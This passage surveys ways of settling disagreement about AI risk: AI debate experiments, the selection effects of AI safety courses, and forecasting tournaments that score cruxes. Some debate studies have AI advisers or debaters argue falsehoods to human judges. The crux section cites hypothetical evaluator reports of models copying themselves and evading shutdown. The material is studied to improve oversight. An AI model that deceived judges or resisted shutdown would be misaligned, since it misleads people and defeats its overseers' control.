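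The later study also had an easier baseline to beat. Parrish and colleagues compared arguments with no arguments, while Michael and colleagues compared two debaters with a single adviser who lies half the time. Such an adviser can make people less accurate than they would be with no advice.

### Judges who already have an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject people have strong feelings about. Thirty-four people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics judged 121 factual claims in 448 debates and 448 sessions with a single adviser. The AI system GPT-4o argued in both and could cite sources. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63 to 70 percent, while a single adviser lowered it from 61 to 60 percent.

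An adviser did the most harm when it argued for a falsehood to judges who had started out right. Only 49 percent of them kept the right answer. People with mainstream views went from right to wrong in 9 percent of debate sessions and 23 percent of adviser sessions. Sceptics of the scientific consensus improved by 7 points after a debate and 5 points after talking to an adviser, and the difference in their final accuracy could easily be chance. The experiment therefore gives much weaker evidence that debate has a special advantage for sceptics.

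*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reported five experiments with 507 human judges. The questions were about ten little-known developments in science and technology, and about half the judges started with a mistaken general belief, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each wrote three arguments of up to 100 words, and the debates used no hidden text or verified quotations. Judges' accuracy rose from 41 percent before the debate to 58 percent after it. With a single adviser, accuracy barely changed, from 51 to 49 percent.

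This result is weaker than it sounds. The percentages fit a group of 92 judges, 38 of whom were right before the debate and 53 after it. Random guessing would get 46 right on average, and 53 or more about one time in eleven. The group also started unusually low, so some improvement was likely anyway. Another group, who read a debate before discussing it, went from 52 to 63 percent correct. That final score is clearly better than guessing, but the gain was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

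| Experiment | Who argued | What judges could consult | Accuracy in the comparison | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | People | Story for 90 seconds | 73% with quotations only | 72% |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | People | Story for up to 5 minutes | 75% with quotations only | 72% |
| Michael and colleagues | People | Verified quotations | 74% with one adviser | 84% |
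| Khan and colleagues | AI | Verified quotations | 78% with one adviser | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | AI | Cited sources | 60% with one adviser | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | AI | Arguments only | 49% with one adviser | 58% |

Debate's advantage over a single adviser has been surprisingly consistent, at about ten points in each experiment. But judges' accuracy fell as they brought stronger opinions and had less evidence they could check, though the questions differed too much to separate the causes. No experiment in the table reached the 90 percent that Barnes and Christiano wanted, although Michael and colleagues estimate that some questions were ambiguous enough to limit even a perfect judge to about 92.5 percent.

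### When judges talk to each other

Carro and colleagues also tested whether discussion makes judges more accurate. After reading a debate, judges talked it over for 3 to 10 minutes in groups of two to four, with a neutral coordinator who encouraged everyone to take part. Accuracy was 63 percent before the discussion and 62 percent after it. Adding up the judges' separate votes without any discussion, with more weight for confident votes, gave the highest accuracy, 65 percent.

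Discussion helped far more on the Wason card puzzle, where one person can prove the answer to the rest. Nobody in Carro's groups could prove anything about an unfamiliar technology, so they could only compare impressions.

Talking can also push people further apart. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie gathered residents of Boulder, a liberal city in Colorado, and of conservative Colorado Springs. Each small group came from one city and discussed climate change, affirmative action and same-sex unions. Afterwards the Boulder groups were more liberal, the Colorado Springs groups were more conservative, and the members of each group agreed with each other more. Psychologists call this group polarisation. In a like-minded group, people mostly hear new arguments for the side they already favour, and those with doubts may keep quiet.

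Carro and colleagues saw a related effect in panels of three AI judges. When all three were copies of one model, a judge in the minority was about three times as likely to change its answer as one in the majority, and judges who were right gave in more often than judges who were wrong. In panels of different models, judges who were wrong gave in more often. The researchers had instructed the models to hold particular beliefs, so this may not apply to people. Still, an AI safety reading group whose members all became interested through the same few books has good reason to invite a sceptic.

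Audience votes at public debates measure persuasion rather than accuracy. A 2016 study of conversational flow in 108 Intelligence Squared debates identified the words each side favoured in its opening speeches and tracked them through the discussion. Winning teams spent more of the discussion on their opponents' points and less on promoting their own. Perhaps audiences like to see debaters address the other side's case, or perhaps teams with good answers are more willing to do so. Responding to opponents also helps judges find the truth. In about a fifth of the debates that Michael's judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to respond to the dishonest one.

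### Why AI risk is harder to judge

In these experiments, somebody always knew the correct answer, and one debater was defending it. Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that at least one debater was completely honest, so judges only had to catch the other in a lie. That is much easier than weighing two cases. In a debate about AI risk, both speakers usually believe what they say, and both may be wrong. When Hanson and Yudkowsky debated at Jane Street, for example, catching Hanson in a mistake would not have shown that Yudkowsky was right.

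Michael and colleagues hid the participants' identities until each debate was over, then told the judge the right answer so that judges could learn from their mistakes. People who judge debates about AI risk, however, often know the speakers, have read them for years or work in the same small field, and they may never find out whether they chose correctly. Michael and colleagues caution that debate might work differently on political or ethical questions, or for judges with firm opinions.

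Arguments about AI risk also tend to be long, and many of their steps are matters of judgement. Someone may be convinced the conclusion is wrong but unable to point to the faulty step, and an audience can't tell this from stubbornness. Ngo faced a similar difficulty in 2021 with the deep patterns that Yudkowsky couldn't explain. Barnes and Christiano expected debate to work badly for this kind of knowledge, which people acquire from many examples rather than step-by-step reasoning. A reader of their update raised another doubt, arguing that false beliefs usually come in sets that protect each other, so that a Christian and an atheist, for example, will each have an answer to any single objection.

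In a 2026 forum thread, *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, one former competitive debater recommended a rule from American school debating that bans new arguments in the closing speeches, because otherwise the last speaker can save the best point until nobody can answer it. Other former debaters thought competitive debating is mostly an example of what goes wrong when people try hard to please a judge. Speakers talk at about 300 words a minute and misuse phrases such as "structural reasons" because judges reward them.

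Organisers of debates on AI risk could still recreate the conditions under which debate has worked. Many disputes include smaller questions that a document can settle, such as what an AI system did in a published test or what a company promised in its safety policy. On those questions, one debater can quote the document, the other can quote what the first left out, and the organiser can check afterwards how many audience members answered correctly.

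## Reading groups become courses, 2020–2026

In 2020 the only regular AI safety activity in Cambridge, England, was a group that met to discuss a paper or blog post. Newcomers couldn't follow the conversation and left, while the regulars had to keep explaining the same basic ideas. Anyone who preferred to study alone had to pick through a mass of unsorted forum posts or find a researcher willing to talk.

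That November Richard Ngo, then a PhD student in Cambridge and later Yudkowsky's opponent in the MIRI conversations, offered to put together a curriculum to take beginners through the subject in order. Dewi Erwan, who worked for the local effective altruism group, organised the discussions. From January to March 2021, Ngo and another researcher, Evan Hubinger, each led a group of five for seven weeks. All ten participants led AI safety groups elsewhere, and the organisers wanted to train them to run discussions in later rounds.

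Erwan expected about 50 applications for the next round, which ran online in the summer of 2021, and received more than 250. He accepted 168 people and found 28 facilitators. Each week, participants read for about two hours and then met for an hour and a half in groups of about five people who knew roughly the same amount. After seven weeks, they could spend another four on a project. The programme became known as AGI Safety Fundamentals. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

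In 2022 Erwan and his colleague Jamie Bernardi founded BlueDot Impact, a non-profit, to run the courses. According to BlueDot Impact's *About us*, 400 people took its first AI safety course that year, and it trained 900 in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024. By 2026 it had trained more than 10,000 people in total, raised $71 million and moved its headquarters to San Francisco.

Most newcomers now start with BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy*, a 25-hour course about where AI is heading and what people could do about it. They can take it over five weeks or five days. Each week or day includes three hours of reading and writing and a two-hour video call with about eight other participants and a facilitator. BlueDot Impact also offers a 40-hour policy course, *Frontier AI Governance*, and a 30-hour technical course for people who already know roughly how developers train language models. All three courses are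 free.

The five-day version suits people who can take a week off work, but it leaves them only a night to think about an objection before the next meeting. Participants in 2021 advised future participants to do the reading several days ahead so they would have time to think about it.

### How many people finish

In summer 2021 about 120 of the 168 participants, or 71 percent, came to at least three quarters of the discussions. One of BlueDot's founders later put the average completion rate at about 75 percent, against perhaps 20 percent for large open online courses. That comparison overstates BlueDot's advantage, because its participants had to apply and be selected, while anyone can join an open course.

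Jones (2024), in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, reports that 67 percent of participants attended the eighth session of that summer's course, compared with 71 percent in the March round. BlueDot had added a week of material, which may explain the drop. Half the participants completed a project, up from 36 percent. These rates affect how to read end-of-course surveys, since the people who answer them tend to be the keenest.

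### Two hours, minute by minute

Early discussion plans were little more than a few open questions. By March 2024 BlueDot was timing each activity. In BlueDot Impact's *Template Session Plan*, which a revised set of plans replaced that June, the session introducing AI safety goes like this:

| Minutes | What the group does |
|---|---|
| 0–15 | Everyone writes down questions about the readings, looks at other people's, and discusses the main ones |
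| 15–20 | Everyone votes on six statements about AI |
| 20–30 | Pairs look for the beliefs behind their different votes |
| 30–50 | The whole group discusses what the pairs found, and everyone writes down a takeaway |
| 50–55 | Break |
| 55–71 | In new pairs, each person explains a case in which an AI system did something its designers hadn't intended |
| 71–95 | Several listeners explain to the group the case they have just heard |
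| 95–110 | Everyone writes down what they learned and gives feedback |

The vote and the conversation after it are a short search for cruxes. Participants vote on their gut response to six statements, such as "AIs will compete with humans for resources". Two of the statements are common reasons not to worry: that people won't hand over control to systems they don't understand, and that good AIs will protect people from bad ones. Pairs who voted differently then have ten minutes to find out why. CFAR gave beginners twice as long to practise double crux. Everyone has to take a position before the most confident person speaks. But they vote in a shared document, with their names beside their answers, so a hesitant person can still copy a neighbour, which a secret vote would prevent with no downside.

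The second exercise tests understanding. Explainers may not look at their notes, and listeners must say from memory what the system was supposed to do, what it did instead, and which type of failure this was. Facilitators could use the same exercise for disagreements by having one person explain a sceptic's argument and the other repeat it to the group. This would work much like an ideological Turing test.

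Pairs also give quiet people a chance to talk. Before the wrap-up, the plan has 44 minutes of whole-group discussion and presentations, and 24 minutes in pairs. If everyone in a group of eight speaks equally, each person gets about five and a half minutes in the whole group and twelve in pairs.

Running these sessions takes some skill. BlueDot Impact used to give its volunteer facilitators two weeks of preparation, and it told applicants that they would practise leading discussions rather than study AI safety itself. It now also employs facilitators who lead five to ten courses each, and it tests them in a mock discussion before hiring them. In an August 2026 guide from BlueDot Impact, an experienced facilitator describes raising a hand when someone has talked for a minute or two, to signal that they have about 30 seconds left. If they carry on, the facilitator sums up their point and calls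 on the next person. The facilitator also moves silently between the pairs' video calls to check that each pair has started.

The same guide advises facilitators to write their own answers to the exercises beforehand, because it is easier to challenge a weak answer with a good one in mind. This is sensible when the question is what went wrong in a known case, but nobody knows how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, and a group discussing that may adopt the facilitator's answer.

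### Reading at home or in the room

In spring 2022, students at Harvard ran a version of Ngo's course with readings to do at home. The Harvard group and its counterpart at MIT then adapted the course so that participants did all the core reading during meetings. The adapted course had eight two-hour sessions, in which everyone read a text in silence, discussed it, and went on to the next. Most readings took no more than 20 minutes. The organisers printed them and gave faster readers extra texts while they waited.

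The organisers thought people understood the texts better when they read them during the meeting, perhaps because nobody was rushing through them just beforehand, or because people could ask a facilitator about a confusing point straight away. They also thought that discussions were better because the texts were fresh in everyone's mind, and that people had more energy when they alternated between reading and talking. But the organisers had designed the new format themselves, and they had changed the curriculum at the same time. A proper test would randomly assign groups to read the same texts at home or in the meeting, then ask everyone the same questions about them.

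Reading in the room takes up a lot of meeting time. The slower readers at Harvard took about one and a half times as long as the faster ones. If a fast reader needs 40 minutes for the day's texts, a slow reader needs an hour, which leaves an hour for discussion. The eight-week course takes 16 hours, compared with 25 for BlueDot's introduction, and the organisers had to leave out some topics, including governance.

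Many student groups evidently think it is worth running sessions without homework. MAIA, a student group at MIT, still sets none in *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), its eight-week programme in small groups. CASI's *AI Alignment Reading Group* (2025), at Carnegie Mellon University, also met for two hours a week without preparation and took its reading list partly from BlueDot's course. The agenda for its first meeting, *AI, AGI, AI Safety*, allotted five minutes to what AI can and can't do, ten to reading about and discussing its impacts and why people are building it, five to what AGI is, and ten to a group discussion that began with what intelligence is.

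BlueDot politely asks people who arrive unprepared to move to another session. The facilitator who wrote the 2026 guide used to let them listen in silence, but found that this still disrupted the session and that they often came unprepared again. Moving them protects those who did the reading, but makes the course harder for people with unpredictable jobs or small children. It also means that the group that reaches the last week will be more committed than the one that started, regardless of how much anyone has learned.

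### Did the course change people, or did some people leave?

Participants in the Harvard programme rated it 8.6 out of 10 on average. The organisers also asked how far people were considering a career in AI safety. The average answer was 4.7 before the programme and 7.4 after it.

The organisers warned that part of this rise probably came from selection. About 45 percent of participants answered the first survey and 65 percent the last, and around 40 percent dropped out in between. As a rough illustration, if 100 people started with an average interest of 4.7, about 60 would have stayed, and 39 of those (65 percent) would have answered the final survey. If these 39 had been at 7.4 since the first day and the other 61 had averaged 3.0, the surveys would give the same results although nobody had changed their mind. If the other 61 had averaged 4.0, the 39 would have started at 5.8 and gained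 1.6 points, instead of the 2.7 that the surveys suggest.

The Cambridge organisers avoided this problem in 2021 by asking each person at the end how likely they now were to pursue a career in AI safety and how likely they had been before. On average people reported a 10 percent increase. Since the same people gave both answers, dropouts can't have produced the difference. The organisers also thought people would answer more honestly than on the application form, where they have a reason to sound keen. But participants had to remember their earlier attitude, and only 83 of 168 answered.

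BlueDot went further and tracked people's later work. For BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI Alignment course impact*, Erwan looked up all 342 people offered a place in 2022. By his estimate, 18 were working on AI safety when they applied, and 123, or 36 percent, were doing so more or less full-time about two years later. The original title described these people as "having an impact". BlueDot changed this to "working on AI safety" after a reader objected that BlueDot knew only that they worked in the field.

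That is an increase of 105 people, but the course doesn't account for all of it, because Erwan notes that 85 of them had already said they wanted to work in the field. The other 20 had planned another career or none, and he believes that most of them would not be in AI safety without the course. At roughly £440 per student, the course cost about £150,000, or £7,500 for each of the 20. That would be cheap if the estimate is right. But Erwan based it on people's old career plans and what they told BlueDot two years later. ChatGPT came out in between, and many people who had never taken a course became interested in AI risk in 2023.

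### Separating teaching from selection

BlueDot received 450 applications in 2022 and turned down 108 people. As a first comparison, it could quite easily look up their careers in the same way. If 30 percent of them had also gone into AI safety, the course probably made little difference. A figure of only 5 percent would be harder to interpret, because BlueDot had picked the applicants it found most promising. Comparing applicants who were narrowly accepted with those who were narrowly rejected would reduce this bias.

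The best study design is a lottery. BlueDot would choose the applicants it considers good enough, draw lots to decide who starts now and who waits, and later ask both groups the same questions. It would have to compare everyone offered a place with everyone told to wait, including the people who dropped out, because excluding them would reintroduce selection bias.

BlueDot's own estimate implies that the course raised the share of participants working in AI safety by about 6 percentage points, from 30 to 36 percent. A study that admitted applicants by lottery would need roughly 950 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting this effect. BlueDot couldn't have run a study that large in 2022, but it trained 3,500 people in 2024. Making half the participants wait two years for the course would be harder than finding enough people.

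Opinions and knowledge are much easier to study. BlueDot has run courses every month since 2025, so people who lose the draw would wait only a few weeks. About 100 people per group would be enough to detect a one-point change on a scale from 0 to 10, given a typical spread of answers. The questions could cover how likely participants think a catastrophe is and how strongly they want to work in the field. It would be even more useful to ask participants for the best arguments for and against a claim, and to have the answers marked by people who don't know which group each participant is in. If the course made people keener to work in the field but no better at setting out these arguments, it would be recruiting more than teaching.

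Some people in the waiting group would find the readings anyway. In the forum post *Reading group for BlueDot AGI Strategy curriculum*, someone who didn't get into the cohort they had applied for invites others to study the same material together. If many people did this, the lottery would measure only what BlueDot adds beyond a self-organized group using the same readings. That would also be useful to know, because facilitators cost money and the reading list is free.

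### Could someone finish unconvinced?

A curriculum affects people's conclusions partly through what it leaves out. *Key Phenomena in AI Risk*, a reading group for researchers from fields such as philosophy and biology, covers only the risks from AI systems that competently pursue the wrong goals. This narrow focus is a good way to teach a difficult argument. Beginners can't judge an objection to an argument they haven't understood, and introducing a new opposing view every week may leave them with only a partial understanding of each. Participants could still finish the programme unconvinced, but they would have to supply most of the objections themselves.

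By contrast, the online philosophy group that assigns opposing texts spends eight weeks on questions such as consciousness, control and what a good future would look like, and invites researchers who disagree with each other. Its organisers say they don't want to convince anyone of a particular view. A sceptic would find support in the readings and could leave with a better version of their own position. Even so, the organisers assume that people need to make sure AI goes well, and they hope participants will find a way to contribute.

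Organisers can also combine the two approaches. A student group in Queensland planned to read a series of blog posts arguing that AI could make this the most important century in history, then spend the seventh week on other writers' posts about the argument's weak points. By then members would know the argument well enough to judge the criticism, but some might have stopped coming. As the comment counts for Grace's *Superintelligence* group showed, the last weeks of a programme are a bad place for essential reading. It would be safer to follow each main argument with its best criticism in the same week.

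Another course, the *AI Safety, Ethics and Society Course*, lets participants write their final project as a critique of AI safety claims they disagree with. This option helps participants who already have doubts, but the others may never have to consider the objections.

BlueDot's courses fall somewhere in between. The governance course asks participants to "defend and revise" their views, and the vote in the 2024 session includes sceptical claims. But a student who led a group through BlueDot's materials found that the readings spent too little time on why AI might be dangerous. This is probably because most people who sign up already think AI is dangerous, but participants who doubt it need those readings.

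### Friends, jobs and money

Many participants valued the people they met as much as the readings. One wrote in 2021 that the curriculum was really good but that the largest benefit was probably being part of a community. Others met people who gave them career advice, in some cases through an app that randomly paired participants for a weekly chat. Another participant said the course got them to read things they had been planning to read for several years.

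The courses also train people to run more courses. The ten group leaders in the first round were there partly to learn how to facilitate. For the round in early 2022, the Cambridge organisers offered each facilitator £800. BlueDot Impact (2026) lets anyone copy its courses, as long as they credit it and use a name of their own. It asks those who do to report how many people finished, what went wrong, and any "standout participants". BlueDot has also given $12.6 million so far in grants to people who want to change careers or start projects.

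Groups without this support can break up quickly. In the summer of 2022, Ninell and a friend ran the course in Berkeley for more than 20 people, most of them visiting for a few months. The group had snacks, assigned roles, a shared folder for notes and a two-day retreat. After the retreat it "pretty much died out", as students went back to university. Two people were still working on projects. Two or three others said the discussions had shaped their plans to some degree, five or six wanted to learn more before deciding on a career, and some had mainly made friends.

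A field with few experts and scattered newcomers needs courses like these. People find it hard to work for years on a problem that nobody around them takes seriously, and a researcher who has learned alone may not know which questions others have already answered. But the friendships and grants that come with the courses also give people a reason to agree with each other.

### The charge of recruitment

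Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues made the broadest version of this criticism in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They looked at the AI safety community's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions, and argued that its ways of attracting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. On this view, outsiders should be wary when the community's members agree, because the community helped to select, teach and employ them.

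A course organiser chooses the readings, admits people who already care about the problem, and puts them in a group led by someone the organiser has trained. The most enthusiastic stay to the end, and some of them become facilitators or receive grants. People who found the arguments weak mostly leave, and they rarely write the next curriculum. After a few rounds, nearly everyone who knows the arguments well will also believe them, even if nobody has been dishonest. This consensus is little evidence that the arguments are good, because the process would have produced a similar one if they were bad, though a newcomer may reasonably give it more weight.

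BlueDot Impact is open about wanting to recruit. Its *Startup studio* says that about 2,000 people work full-time on AI safety and that the world needs 100,000 by 2030. An older account of its strategy put finding "great people" first. The introductory course is for people who have already concluded that the companies building AGI have no serious plan for making it go well. Its advertising page quotes four leaders in politics and technology, each warning about what AI could do. In the first proper session of the 2024 course, participants imagined that a company would release a dangerously capable AI within 24 hours. They had 12 minutes to agree on a plan. The exercise is engaging, but it assumes the danger is real and covers only how to respond.

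BlueDot's measure of success is further evidence of this. In its figures for 2022, BlueDot counts a participant who gets a job at a safety organisation as a success, even if they understood little of the course, but doesn't count one who understood it thoroughly and decided that others overstate the risk.

Critics also worry about deference, the habit of adopting a view because respected people hold it. Participants in 2021 were pleased that their groups treated AI risk as a real concern rather than science fiction, partly because they had now met people who took it seriously. Meeting such people can help someone get past a lazy dismissal, but it is still social pressure and would work just as well for a false belief. When the organisers asked how participants' views of the risk had changed, 42 percent were more concerned, 5 percent were less concerned and 49 percent hadn't changed their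 view. The student who found the readings too thin on the basic case also noticed that people stayed with their friends and were reluctant to share opinions they weren't sure of. The experiment with groups in Colorado showed that discussion among people who already agree can make them more extreme.

These figures aren't evidence that anyone was misled. If the arguments are strong, people who study them should become more worried, and half the respondents' level of concern didn't change. Some of the 5 percent who became less concerned said they understood the subject better and had learned how much researchers disagree, which is what a good course should teach a sceptic. Another participant concluded that the community was too insular and needed people from other disciplines.

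The organisers' main reply is that they want informed recruits. At its launch, BlueDot Impact said that participants should "engage deeply and critically" with the literature. Most applicants are already interested, so without a course they might spend months reading blog posts with no one to question them. Some organisers also count a departure as a success. A small AI governance group at Oxford was pleased when its discussions led one member to decide that the field wasn't the right career for them. In 2021 a participant who had been wondering about AI safety for five years realised that it didn't suit them. But both were judging whether they would be good at the work, and neither had rejected the case for doing it.

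Organisers have also changed some of their methods. In Berkeley, Ninell asked people not to mention their backgrounds, so that nobody could win an argument by saying where they had worked. People seemed to defer less and had to explain their claims. Some still showed off their knowledge of mathematics, but Ninell thought this was far less of a problem than citing an employer. The rule requires no extra resources, but it would be hard to use in a course whose facilitators are chosen for their expertise.

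In a newer exercise from BlueDot Impact, participants write a plan for the next six months and ask their group, their friends or an AI model for the strongest argument that it is wrong. They are supposed to consider that their chosen work may not be important at all. This comes closer to examining the premise than anything in the 2024 session, but it comes late, after participants have spent hours deciding how to contribute, and most of the people they ask have just done the same. A sceptic would be a harder test, and BlueDot could invite one in the first week, before anyone has made a plan.

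## Forecasting tournaments and adversarial collaborations, 2022–2026

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how people make predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It offered prizes to people who could persuade a determined sceptic. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. The institute wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether those who forecast the near future accurately held particular views on extinction.

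*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process in which participants were supposed to forecast accurately and write explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. They worked alone at first, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally looked at another team's work. Rewarding explanations that improve other people's forecasts is an improvement on an audience vote, because a speaker in an Oxford-style debate gains from every convert, while the tournament was meant to reward only persuasion that moved people towards the truth. But it couldn't do this for forecasts of extinction by 2100, which nobody could score in time.

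The experts and superforecasters hardly converged. The median AI expert gave a 12 percent chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 2.13 percent. Experts were also more worried about nuclear weapons and biological threats, but the difference was much larger for AI. In his Astral Codex Ten blog post *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander recalls that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill were supposed to combine into good shared estimates.

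Readers suggested several reasons for the failure. Alexander thought many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about AI, and that a few months spent discussing them alongside a dozen other questions was too little time to absorb them. One participant complained that team discussions had dwindled. Another, Peter McCluskey, had spent so long on LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten that intelligent people could regard recent AI progress as hype, and he was unprepared to argue with them.

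### A second attempt with 22 people

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people, more time and a single topic. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe an adversarial collaboration between 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. They chose the sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, from tournament participants who had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1 percent and had explained their forecasts well. For the concerned group, they wanted people likely to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10 percent. They started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and searched more widely among AI safety and general researchers after that.

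They defined "existential catastrophe" as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either the population below 1 million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. A disaster that killed most people but allowed a recovery would not count.

The sceptics were probably hard to move, because they had already been through one tournament designed to persuade them and had finished it with estimates below 1 percent. The researchers had also looked for people whose views were far apart, so the gap between the groups is not evidence of how widely experts in general disagree.

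Before the discussions, the sceptics read Holden Karnofsky's series of posts on why this could be the most important century, along with other material recommended by Open Philanthropy staff. Most of them also attended three question sessions with specialists in AI risk. Over eight weeks the two groups argued on a private forum, where moderators opened threads on the main disagreements and stepped in when exchanges became combative. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. They had to summarise each other's views and then look for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The concerned group had no comparable introduction to the sceptics' case, so the design tested whether sceptics could be persuaded more thoroughly than it tested whether concerned participants could be.

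The institute paid participants by the hour, for up to ten hours a week. Pay probably matters for this format. Alexander had earlier run adversarial collaboration contests on his previous blog, Slate Star Codex, in which pairs of readers who disagreed about a question researched it and wrote a joint essay. Many pairs dropped out before submitting one. Dropouts waste effort and also make the method look better than it is, because pairs who dislike each other or can't agree on wording are most likely to quit, and readers see only the essays by pairs who got along.

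### What changed in eight weeks

| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and another corrected a typing error. The medians moved about 5 points closer, but the discussions explain only part of this change. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were starting to pay attention to AI risk. Three of the six who became less worried gave that attention as their reason. One participant said they changed their mind after learning more about how often species died out after humans appeared. There was no comparison group that followed the news but skipped the debates, so nobody can separate the effects of the two.

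The collaboration tested Alexander's explanation for the first failure. In a survey at the end, participants named the three best arguments on each side. Both groups gave much the same case for low risk: extinction would need many things to go wrong, killing everyone is hard, and the arguments for danger are mostly theoretical. Both also listed the fast pace of AI progress, the difficulty of alignment and companies' incentives to be careless as reasons for concern. This resembles an ideological Turing test, although nobody checked whether readers could tell which answers came from people who believed them. The answers are still good evidence that the sceptics had understood the main arguments and were not persuaded by them.

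Understanding a list of arguments may be easier than understanding why someone finds them convincing. Some participants thought the other side had misread them or got facts wrong. Seven of the 11 sceptics were satisfied with the concerned group and one was dissatisfied. Six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied with the sceptics and three were dissatisfied.

### How to score a crux

The participants and researchers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of them events that might happen by 2030. They turned the most promising into 33 questions that took about ten minutes each to forecast, and spent about an hour each on another four. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers could then calculate how likely each person should consider a catastrophe if the event didn't happen.

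They used two scores. The first, the value of information, measures how much one person expects to learn. Call someone's probability of catastrophe *p*, and their probability that the crux event happens *c*. Their forecast will become *p*₁ if it happens and *p*₀ if it doesn't. The person's uncertainty about a catastrophe is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*),

using logarithms to base 10. This is zero for someone who is certain and highest for someone at 50 percent. The value of information is the average drop in uncertainty:

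*H*(*p*) − [*c* *H*(*p*₁) + (1 − *c*) *H*(*p*₀)].

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 20 percent. She thinks there is a 35 percent chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, her forecast will rise to 28 percent, and otherwise it will fall to 15.7 percent. Learning the answer would reduce her uncertainty from 0.217 to an average of 0.213. That is about 2 percent of the reduction she would get from learning whether the catastrophe will happen, which makes the question a fairly good crux by the study's standards.

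A dramatic event can score badly because it is unlikely. If AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030, the median sceptic's forecast would rise from 0.1 to 1.3 percent. But the sceptics gave this only about a 0.25 percent chance, so they expected to learn almost nothing from finding out whether it happened. Rosenberg and colleagues call such events red flags.

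The second score, the value of discrimination, measures how much closer two people can expect their views to be once they know the answer. It is highest for pairs who disagree only about whether the crux is true, as Ruth and Tom did in the simplest version of their dispute.

### Blake, Yael and the evaluators

The question that did most to bring sceptics and concerned participants together was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could devise ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off "in the wild". METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Rosenberg and colleagues work through the answers of two participants under the pseudonyms Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, from the concerned group, because their result was the median among all 121 pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant.

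| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators report these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If evaluators report them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

To average the last two gaps, the researchers need a single probability that the evaluators will report the abilities. They take the geometric mean of the two people's odds. Blake's odds are 0.15 ÷ 0.85 = 0.176 and Yael's are 0.315 ÷ 0.685 = 0.460. The geometric mean is 0.285, which corresponds to a probability of 22.2 percent. The expected gap is then

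0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 points.

The answer should narrow the gap between Blake and Yael by about 1 point, from nearly 23. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate a remaining gap of 21.48 points and a reduction of 5.35 percent, because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale.

Most of this small gain comes from the case in which the evaluators don't report the dangerous abilities. Yael then becomes a little less worried, which narrows the gap without closing it. If the evaluators do report them, Yael becomes more worried, Blake's view barely changes, and the gap widens.

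The expected gain also depends on whose odds are right. The average gap after the answer is 22.7 points, the same as now, if Yael's 31.5 percent is right, and 20.9 points if Blake's 15 percent is right. Yael can't expect the evidence to lower Yael's forecast, because anyone who expected that should lower their forecast today. Blake, however, does expect it to. A crux like this narrows the expected gap only because the two disagree about how it will turn out.

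The same question would remove much more of the disagreement between other pairs, including about 23 percent of that between Flint, a sceptic, and Riley, who thought the dangerous abilities were more likely than not to appear. It was the best available crux for 49 of the 121 pairs. Some members of the concerned group thought a positive finding would mean that dangerous AI was coming sooner, while others would be reassured that testers had caught the abilities in time.

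### Questions that drive the groups apart

Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster would put AI extinction at 5 percent or more by 2030. For the concerned group, it was whether three of five named alignment researchers, among them Christiano, Soares and Ngo, would halve their estimates. Participants probably assumed that people whose reasoning they trusted would change their minds only if there were good evidence, and were not planning to copy them.

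| Event by 2030 | Chance, concerned | Chance, sceptics | Catastrophe if it happens, concerned | Catastrophe if it happens, sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.10% |
| Median superforecaster reaches 5% for extinction | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1.0% |
| Informed people agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.10% |
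| Two major powers at war for a year or more | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.20% |
| Evaluators report self-copying and evasion of shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1.0% |

The figures are medians, so no single participant necessarily held all the views in a row. In the third row, both groups gave a theoretical solution a 5 percent chance, but they disagreed widely about its effect. The concerned group thought it would nearly remove the danger, while the median sceptic thought it would change nothing.

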